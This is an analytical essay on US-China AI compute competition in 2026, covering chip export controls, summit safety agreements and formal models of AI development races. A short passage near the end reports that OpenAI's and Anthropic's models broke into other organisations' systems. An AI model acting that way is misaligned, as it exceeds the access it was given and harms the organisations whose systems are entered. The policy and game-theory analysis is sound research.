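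Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. A developer in China can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train a model there without any chip entering China. In diversion, someone tells the exporter that the chips are going to a permitted country and then sends them to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the United States suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips. Megaspeed also rents compute in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, so it may have used both routes.

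No public source gives a reliable total for either route. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses foreign compute unless suppliers check their customers' identities. Estimates based on chips located in China or owned by Chinese companies therefore understate the compute Chinese labs can use.

### What China can withhold

China produces nearly all the world's gallium and dominates rare earths. In December 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, including goods for advanced chip production. This rule resembled the American rule on foreign products made with American technology.

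China then suspended the gallium ban and the October rules for about a year. According to the Federal Register (2025), the United States suspended its September 2025 rule, which had extended restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, until 9 November 2026. Each side kept its controls ready for use, which gave the other a reason to keep to the truce.

In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were needed to restart China's shipments of essential materials. Lutnick had a motive to make an unpopular decision look unavoidable, but the exchange shows that a country with far less compute can still win concessions over compute.

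China's mineral leverage may shrink if other countries build refineries, and each threat gives them another reason to do so. The technology controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 rely instead on its AI models. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The October 2026 AsiaOne article *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports.

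China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. These controls would give Beijing little leverage over American labs, which have better models. They matter more to countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models in case the United States cuts them off.

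### From Washington to Shenzhen

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had negotiated it with Vice Premier He Lifeng.

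In November attention turned to Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead the company. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), relaying CNN's reporting, describes a split in Trump's cabinet over tighter rules on overseas data centres. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted them, while Lutnick's department had resisted them for some time.

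On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi again, the Commerce Department filed the new rule. Its BIS (2026) press release stated, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Anyone shipping advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
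- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned users.
- Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, which is by 17 February 2027, or face limits on future exports.

The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,840, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger. If 760 H100s ran all year at 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough compute for small models without a licence, but not enough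 for a frontier training run of normal length.

The November rule has a firmer legal basis than the June order against Anthropic, which treated using a model as exporting it. The rule covers chip shipments and makes the licence depend on who will use the chips. For chips already installed abroad, Washington's main threat is to block the data centre's next order. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The rule also formally rescinded most of the Biden administration's AI export framework, including its controls on model weights.

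The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. They again made progress on trade and said they wanted stable relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved.

| Meeting | AI safety | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | AI dialogue, incident channel, faster work on military crisis communications | Continued work through a Board of Trade |
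| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI, human involvement in military decisions | About $60 billion in tariff cuts, more Chinese purchases of American farm goods, truce kept until 10 January 2027 |

The tariff figure and the phrase "minimum guardrails" come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Ng puts the tariff framework agreed at the earlier meetings at $30 billion, so some of the $60 billion may not be new.

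Bessent announced the military understanding the next day. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The understanding goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a major action, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

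The safety outcomes are all procedures or principles, and none obliges a lab in either country to test a model, admit an auditor or delay a release. The incident channel could change behaviour if officials use it, since a government that learns early of another country's runaway model can warn its own companies. The trade outcomes are easier to check because customs officials record tariffs and soybean shipments.

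The argument over Megaspeed continued in Washington after the summit. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked for records of the government's investigation. Some American officials had expected Beijing to wait until Trump left China before responding to the new rule. The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

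Trump's defence of Lutnick is unusually direct evidence of China's influence on American policy. He said Lutnick might have put off action against Megaspeed because acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China". If so, fear of retaliation delayed a control that other officials wanted. But Trump was guessing at the motive of a cabinet secretary he wanted to keep, and Commerce and the Justice Department say they had been investigating the company since 2024.

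### Promises between a leader and a challenger

A commitment problem may keep two governments that both fear AI accidents from agreeing on more than a hotline if the balance of power between them is shifting. James Fearon applied this idea to rising and declining states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A declining state may fight a rival that has no plan to attack it, because it expects worse terms later. The rival would promise to be moderate to avoid the war, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

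Robert Powell worked out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) when such a shift makes agreement impossible. A simple version has a leader and a challenger who divide gains worth 100 in each of four rounds. Either can break off relations at any time, which destroys a fraction k of the gains and fixes each side's share of the rest for good, according to its strength at that moment. The leader would get a share p₁ if it broke off now and p₂ if the break came later. With N later rounds, and each round's gains counted as 1, it does better to break off now if

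(1 + N) × p₁(1 − k) > 1 + N × [1 − (1 − p₂)(1 − k)]

The left side is what the leader gets from an immediate break. The right side is what it gets from the best peaceful deal it can hope for. In that deal, the leader takes everything in the first round, and in each later round it takes everything except what the challenger could get by breaking off.

Suppose the two sides can share gains of 100 in each of four rounds, and a break destroys 20% of those gains. If the leader breaks off now, it takes 75% of what remains, which is 60 a round or 240 in total. If it waits, its share will be lower after the first round. If the share will fall only to 50%, the challenger can then insist on 40 a round, so the leader can get up to 100 + 3 × 60 = 280 by staying at peace. If the share will fall to 30%, the challenger can insist on 56 a round, and peace gives the leader at most 100 + 3 × 44 = 232. The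 leader therefore breaks off, although this destroys 80 that the two could have shared. To prevent the break, the challenger would have to promise to take no more than about 53 a round in later rounds, even though it could then get 56.

The shift therefore has to be large and fast compared with the harm a break would cause. By that standard, China's progress in chips gives the United States little reason for a drastic step, since Somala and Bye expect Huawei to be about as far behind in 2030 as it is now. The case for acting while the lead lasted would be stronger if the shift were faster, for instance because China learned early to make its own advanced lithography machines.

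China may not be the rising side, though. Parrack argues that as AI improves, a compute advantage increasingly becomes an advantage in research speed and manpower. If that is right, the United States will pull further ahead, and China is the side with a reason to act early. China's position in minerals may also weaken as the United States and its partners in Pax Silica build other supply chains. Beijing would then have reason to use its mineral controls while they were still effective, and to doubt that Washington would be generous once it no longer needed Chinese gallium.

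Suppose the two countries agreed that China would submit its largest models to outside tests and that the United States would sell it more chips. Washington would worry that China would stop the tests once it had enough chips of its own, and Beijing would worry that the United States would stop the sales once it had learned what Chinese models could do. American policy in 2026 gave Beijing grounds for its worry. BIS eased its licensing in January, but on 31 May its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences. The November rule came less than two months after a friendly summit.

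A president's promise would not bind Congress. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes measures that would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. A future president could also reverse any concession Trump made.

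Smaller steps would reduce the problem. If the United States released chips in instalments and China allowed a round of tests before each one, neither side could gain much by cheating at any single step. However, China would keep the chips already delivered, so it would need each new instalment less. Rented compute suits such an exchange better. The November rule requires a licence for large rentals, so Washington could in principle offer them as a reward and later withdraw them. But China would then have to accept a dependence that its government wants to end.

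### Whether chips can buy a safety deal

Supporters of controls can argue that China's shortage of chips gives it a reason to make concessions on safety. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough for customers at home. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Because the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, three million of them would provide about 37 times the compute at Horinger. An offer of that size should be worth a good deal to Beijing.

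The Council on Foreign Relations, however, wants to keep the controls and does not propose trading them. It argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, on which a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to about four times Nvidia's output in 2026. Both sources still agree that China will be short of chips for years.

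Washington has had leverage from its chip export controls since 2022 but has not used it for safety. When it relaxed controls in 2025, it got minerals in return. The conditions it attached to chip sales in January 2026 protect American supply and keep chips from military users, but they do not require Chinese labs to test their models. The controls also give Washington leverage only if it would lift them in return for something. Many members of Congress regard any sale of advanced chips to China as dangerous, so Beijing may reasonably conclude that no safety promise would be enough to get the controls lifted.

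The United States could use chips as leverage in AI safety bargaining with China, but American officials would have to rank safety above other things they want from China. They would also need to persuade Congress to accept the exchange before offering it.

### Whether controls defeat themselves

MacCarthy holds that export controls are "a policy of the past". He argues that Chinese officials do not want American chips in their AI systems because the United States could exploit that dependence at any time. In his account, they would rather use slower Huawei chips for some years than be permanently vulnerable, and controls only help them persuade Chinese companies to switch. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this exit from dependence.

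Chinese companies have begun to switch from Western to Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. SemiAnalysis had found that DeepSeek served most of its users on Western hardware and that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. But by December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. However, it is easier to move a model's live traffic to new chips than to move its training.

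But this argument conflates the demand for Chinese chips with the ability to make them. Controls on Nvidia's sales raise demand for Huawei's chips, but controls on lithography machines and memory prevent Huawei from making enough to meet it. MacCarthy's account of Beijing's motives also suggests that China would keep switching to domestic chips even if Washington lifted the sales controls, since Washington could always reimpose them. Lifting them might slow the switch by letting private companies buy Nvidia's better chips, if the Chinese government allowed it.

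The events of November offer a rough test of whether new controls destroy the trust that safety talks need. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the Huang scandal had ended "already faint hopes" for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy predicted that the talks would survive, and they did, even though Washington tightened its controls three days before the meeting. This counts against the claim that any new control ruins safety talks. It does not settle whether controls prevent more ambitious agreements, because what the presidents agreed to in Shenzhen required little trust.

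### Whether to negotiate chips and safety apart

The record of 2026 best supports those who would keep safety talks separate from competition over chips. Both governments want to avoid a war started by a machine error, whoever has more chips. Bessent said of the military understanding that "there's nothing to do with competition" in it. An incident channel is also largely self-enforcing. Each country gains from a warning whether it is ahead or behind, so the shift in power that undermines other promises hardly affects this one.

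Chinese officials may want more cooperation on AI safety for reasons unrelated to the compute gap. MacCarthy cites a report on frontier AI safety from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a body affiliated with China's internet regulator, that assesses risks in much the same terms as Western researchers. He thinks China is ready to address cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control. If so, the two governments could compare test methods and incident reports without agreeing on exports of Nvidia chips.

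Standards that affect who is ahead are harder to agree on. A pause in large training runs would preserve the American lead, so China would probably want chips or some other compensation for accepting it. The United States would lose some of the benefit of its extra compute and would want to verify that China had stopped too. Even a testing rule affects the competition if the tests reveal how capable a model is. An agreement on such standards that left out chips would ignore each side's main reason for refusing.

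The AI dialogue and the chip controls are also less separate in practice than the two lists of outcomes suggest. Bessent negotiated the dialogue, and his department wrote the chip rule. He could keep a dispute over chips from interrupting work on the incident channel, or threaten to suspend the channel to win the dispute. Agreements on reporting incidents and keeping humans in command have a fair chance of lasting while the chip controls remain, but a mutual limit on training would probably have to be part of a bargain over chips.

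## Whether a compute lead makes developers more careful

Nothing the United States and China agreed to in 2026 obliges a lab to slow down, so a developer's caution still depends mostly on its own incentives. Concentrated compute might improve those incentives, because a lab far ahead of its rivals can test a model for months and still be first. But that lab also has reason to defend its lead, and a developer that has fallen behind may take larger risks to catch up. Formal models of AI races by economists and philosophers show when each effect is stronger.

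### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the model that most later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

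A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses

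s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. With e = 1, a narrow lead of 0.1 gives a 90% risk and a wide lead of 0.4 gives 60%. With e = 0.5, the same leads give 80% and 20%. Going from no precautions to complete safety costs a team one unit of capability, so a lead of 0.4 covers 40% of that cost. These percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show that a lead buys more safety when developers mind losing less.

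*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this property. In its model, developers pledge to donate a share of any enormous profit, so less depends on who wins. If e = 1, the pledge is half the profit, and developers consider the donations 20% as bad as a disaster, then effective enmity falls to 0.56 and the risk at a lead of 0.4 falls from 60% to 28%.

A lead has this effect only if the teams know about it. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety, but the distance to the next team doesn't affect their choice. The table gives the disaster risk averaged over all possible races, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

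| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the average risk because many races are close, and teams that know they are close cut their precautions. The average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1), so with μ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, which is why extra teams make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

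The finding about information depends on the model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners nearly guarantees victory.

A more serious limitation is that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can use its lead only for safety. A real lab could instead use it to train a stronger model or start earning money sooner.

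### What the price of compute does

Armstrong and colleagues assign capability at random, whereas Jensen and colleagues let developers buy it. Each developer pays for compute and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute spent on performance and on safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more of it. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The result s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

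Suppose compute becomes more expensive and a developer halves its spending on both safety and capability. Its safety odds change by a factor of (½)^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds improve by 19%, because having a much less capable system to make safe outweighs doing less safety work. If θ is 0.5 instead, the odds worsen by 16%. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher compute price raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

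A chip tax therefore does not necessarily improve safety, and θ cannot be inferred from chip prices. Jensen and colleagues mention one hint that θ may be low, a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow. That result dates from 2022 and concerns chatbots, so it is weak evidence about keeping control of much more capable systems.

A supplier or government can also charge developers different prices for compute. Jensen and colleagues hold one developer's price fixed and lower the other's. Unless θ is low, safety initially falls, because the subsidised developer buys more performance and both developers are still in a contest that rewards it. As the subsidised price approaches zero, the rival can no longer compete, and the subsidised developer has enough cheap compute to both win and be safe, so the probability of avoiding disaster approaches 100%.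 This result assumes a fixed prize. If a better model also earns more, even a developer without rivals has a reason to put compute into performance.

A subsidy of ordinary size is hard to target. In one test, one developer gets twice as much performance from its compute as the other, and the subsidy halves the price one of them pays. If safety gets only slightly harder as performance rises, it is better to subsidise the weaker developer, because subsidising the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners. If safety gets much harder, subsidising the stronger developer is better than subsidising the weaker one, but giving no subsidy can be better still.

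Subsidising the more careful developer can also go wrong. When only the winner can cause a disaster, this subsidy is the right choice if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but if the developers' views differ only moderately, subsidising the less careful one may do more good. For a similar case, in which the developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, Jensen and colleagues explain that a reckless developer drops its precautions if it falls behind, whereas a careful one keeps most of them. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many numerical examples but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

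American export controls work somewhat like such a subsidy, since they make compute more expensive for Chinese labs than for American ones. If β is 0.5, the nine-to-one American advantage that Parrack estimates would give three times the performance and a 75% chance of winning against China as a single rival. The remaining 25% chance is probably enough to keep China in the race, and Chinese models are only six to nine months behind. The controls have therefore created a substantial lead, but not one large enough to make China give up, and in this range a larger lead may lower safety.

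### Whether the leader would pause

Two of the people behind Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Their model asks when a state would halt out of self-interest. Two states each choose either to pause and make AI safe or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A pause is temporary, so a state that pauses can still win. If both choose the same, the state ahead by Δ wins with probability

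P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where σ represents uncertainty about the technology. With σ at 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 0.3 gives 95%. With σ at 0.2, the same leads give only 62% and 82%. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Let C be the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, and W the advantage of winning over losing, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. The laggard will join a leader that pauses if

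C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

and the leader will pause even while the laggard races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The table applies these formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The last two columns assume C = 2 for both states, so a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Lead | Laggard joins a pause if C is at least | Leader pauses alone if C is at least | Outcome at C = 2 | Risk of catastrophe |
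|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Both pause or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 0 | Only the laggard races | 3% |

A wide lead makes the leader careful. With a lead of 0.3, it pauses regardless of what the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard becomes harder to restrain as it falls behind, since it has so little to gain from a fair contest, but even if it races, it wins only 18% of the time.

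A modest lead is worse than a wide lead or no lead. Equal states can both pause if they trust each other. At a lead of 0.1, the laggard races even if the leader pauses, so the leader races too. Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to race is strongest near parity. With these settings, it is strongest at a lead of about 0.13.

Greater uncertainty and smaller prizes both make pausing easier. For equal states, the cost at which they can pause together falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if uncertainty (σ) doubles, and by roughly as much if the prize (W) drops to 0.7.

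The model uses one value of C for both states, but each will act on its own belief about the danger. A laggard that thinks the danger is exaggerated will race even if the leader thinks it is severe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing polls, open letters and new safety institutes. But one of their examples is the Biden order, which Trump has since revoked.

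*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. The prospect of a catastrophe deters racing only if restraint reduces the danger. For Roussel and colleagues it does, because a state that pauses may still win and deploy a safe system. If a rival is certain to deploy a dangerous system anyway, holding back does not protect a state from the catastrophe.

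### Fewer developers

Concentration can also mean fewer competitors rather than a larger gap between them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spreading the same resources over more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of disaster if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda says in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer if another firm caused a disaster, so it may as well try to win.

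Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous when it is above. A cap on compute could therefore make AGI safer in a market with many firms and more dangerous in a market with few.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh compare two competing firms with a monopolist. A firm in their model can permanently stop developing and keep earning from what it has built. It prefers to stop once the percentage profit gain from further progress falls below the risk of disaster from that progress. Suppose another month of progress raises a monopolist's profit by 5%, and the profit of a firm with an equally advanced rival by 8%. If the monthly risk starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, the monopolist stops after five months. Two competitors stop between the fifth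 month and the eighth, provided each sees immediately when the other stops.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect of extra competitors. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its compute to safety and divides the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all of them. With N labs, each therefore counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds, but it keeps the full benefit of arriving sooner. It accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least

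N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of leading the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader. For three labs, Gan's values give 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule for all the labs, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

| Labs | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
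|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the risk at full speed is only 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The labs are also identical, so the model cannot show what happens when one of them has more compute. Extra labs bring their own compute in Gan's model, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among the labs. Danger rises with the number of labs in both models, which makes that result more convincing.

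The two models give different impressions of how much one careful lab can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should respond to a credible commitment to slower development by slowing down themselves. In Gan's calibration, when one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. Rivals may even speed up in response to a small cut if the prize for leading is small compared with what every lab earns regardless.

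Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, whose audits do not limit how fast labs develop. A lab gains as much from speed as it did before, so the accord does not slow the race. If the audits led every lab to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute, racing labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if the same safety work came with a common rule on speed. But Gan does not model how the audits work, and an auditor whose bad report delayed a release would affect speed too.

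Eliminating leads also slows the labs in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of what it added to the shared knowledge, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs withhold some findings and publish others late.

Competition can hurry developers or slow them down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads to premature deployment, especially when competing systems are technologically similar. But a firm may also wait too long, to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risks itself.

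### Leads that rivals cannot see

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that stopping is permanent. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of top speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

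Let α be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace for long. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is stable, but racing regardless of what the rival does is not. Between these limits, both are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Raising g to 0.75 would halve both, so firms would keep to a safe pace at lower levels of danger.

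In this model, a leader that slows down loses its lead, because the follower races until it draws level. In one example, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down earns 0.340 by waiting and 0.345 by racing, so it races. If it expects the rival to slow down once they are level, it waits. The lead and the danger are the same in both cases, so a lead alone does not determine how careful the leader is.

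Firms often have better models internally than those they have released. If rivals see a new model only after a delay, a firm can start racing unnoticed and keep much of the lead it gains. At a constant hazard of 0.9 and with α, β and g as above, steady pacing is worth 0.40 to a firm and open racing 0.345, but racing that the rival never detects is worth up to 0.417. Secret racing becomes the better choice when the delay is long enough for a racing firm to multiply its profit by about 3.4 while its rival stands still. If the danger is high enough, pacing remains the better choice however long the delay.

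Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking internal research. This conflicts less than it seems to with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because teams in their race move only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its precautions. When firms can respond to each other over time, information also lets a firm see that its rival has slowed down. However, *Racing to Ruin* finds that quick detection also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

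A developer's compute lead is easier to observe than the capabilities of its models, so a rival may know that it has fewer chips without knowing whether its models are far behind.

### Which assumptions matter most

| Assumption | Concentration lowers risk if | The effect disappears or reverses if |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the lead | The runner-up knows that it cannot overtake safely (Armstrong and colleagues) | Nobody knows who leads, or a firm can race in secret (Fudenberg and Koh) |
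| Size of the lead | Rivals can no longer compete (Jensen and colleagues) | The lead is modest and the laggard still has a chance |
| Cost of losing | Losers share in the benefits (Bova and colleagues) | The winner takes everything, so the laggard gambles |
| Beliefs about risk | The laggard also fears a catastrophe (Roussel and colleagues) | The laggard thinks the danger small and races while the leader pauses |
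| Number of developers | Each additional developer adds pressure to hurry (Gan; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Teams know only their own strength and skill matters most |

The case for fewer developers is stronger than the case for a larger lead. In models with quite different assumptions, extra competitors usually add danger, and the exception arises only when teams know very little about each other. A larger lead reliably reduces danger only when it is large enough to end the contest, and an increase that leaves the contest open can add to the danger.

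The United States has a large lead in compute, but its labs do not have large leads over one another. If performance grows with the square root of compute, as in Jensen and colleagues' example, the five American labs' estimated compute in December 2025 implies that OpenAI would have a 24% chance of winning a race among them and SpaceXAI would have a 14% chance. If they had equal compute, each would have a 20% chance. An American lab that delays a release may therefore be at little risk of falling behind China but still lose its place to another American lab.

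### What leading developers have done

Events in 2026 show no clear relation between a developer's compute and its caution. OpenAI, probably the largest user of compute, halted a release over safety concerns two months after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic, with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, gave METR's staff unusual access, but its models had also entered other organisations' systems.

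Moonshot, which almost certainly has less compute than either, released Kimi K3's weights despite its weak safeguards. This fits what the models predict for a developer that is behind, although open weights are also a way to win users.

Comparing states gives no clearer answer. The European Union has far less compute than the United States but stricter AI rules. However, those rules mostly restrain other countries' labs, so they are a poor measure of how careful Europe would be if it had the compute lead.

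Statements by the companies' chief executives fit the models better. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Amodei's essay in September, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all supported pacing development. Their labs range from the largest user of compute among the five to the smallest, so support for a joint slowdown does not seem to depend on being ahead. However, executives risk little by expressing support while no joint slowdown is on offer.

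Experiments with people can isolate the effect of falling behind. Situational Intelligence's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to develop less safely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game to compare people with language models. In each round, a company moves forward by 1 if it develops safely or by 1.5 if it doesn't, and every unsafe choice raises the chance that it loses everything at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average. A setback in this game ruins only the company that took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could also ruin its careful rivals. Players might therefore take even more risks if the game included a shared disaster.

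A proper comparison of these cases would need figures that are missing for how long each lab tested its model, how long it delayed the release because of what it found, and how much compute it spent on safety. Gan's 5% for safety is an assumption, and the estimates of the labs' total compute do not separate safety work from other uses. Testing time is also an ambiguous measure of care, because a lab may test longer when its model is more dangerous.

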